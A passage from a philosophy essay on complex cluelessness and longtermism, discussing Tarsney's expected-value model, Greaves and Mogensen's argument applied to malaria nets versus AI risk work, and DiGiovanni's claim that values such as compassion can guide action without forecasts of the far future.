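Uncertainty about r raises the expected value of the long-term project. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the difference lasts 100 years and a 1% chance that it lasts a million. The average is then about 10,100 years, which makes the project about ten times as valuable as malaria prevention. But 99% of that average comes from the unlikely case, which again raises the worry about letting small probabilities decide everything. Tarsney concludes that long-term work does well for people who simply maximise expected value, but that on some views of the future the case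 for it depends on tiny chances of enormous benefits.

Tarsney's model accounts for influence that fades, but it assumes that the project initially pushes in the right direction. If reasonable estimates of p include negative ones, the project's value could be positive or negative whatever r is, and estimates of that value differ more the longer the effects last. So Tarsney has a good answer to the objection that the distant future is too noisy to influence, but not to complex cluelessness.

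### Is AI risk work a special case?

Greaves and Mogensen developed the argument with malaria nets as their main example, so it can't be an objection to AI risk work alone. A donor who follows the maximality rule and counts all future people has no impartial reason to prefer either nets or AI risk work to the other. The claim that nobody knows whether AI safety research helps in the long run is probably right, but it isn't a reason to buy nets instead, because nobody knows whether nets help in the long run either.

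Nets do have one advantage, since researchers have measured their immediate benefit, while the main intended benefit of AI risk work is disputed. That advantage can settle the choice for someone who brackets distant effects or gives them little weight, but not for someone who counts them in full, because it is like the half unit added to the range above.

The problem also arises outside charity. Greaves points out that people face the same kind of uncertainty when they choose a degree, decide whether to have children or consider giving up caffeine, and it doesn't paralyse them. She suggests that altruists' unease may be mistaken, or may have another source. DiGiovanni replies that people understand everyday choices well enough for their guesses to be useful, whereas the consequences for all beings over all time are far beyond anyone's understanding. This is a difference of degree, and it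 is hard to say exactly where guesses stop being useful.

DiGiovanni thinks impartial altruism can't currently guide anyone's choices, but that honesty, compassion and other values still can. Compassion for a sick child is a reason to buy bed nets, and a wish to protect one's family from a dangerous technology is a reason to work on AI. People who act on reasons like these don't need to know how the next million years will go, but they can't cite the number of future lives at stake as a reason others must join them.
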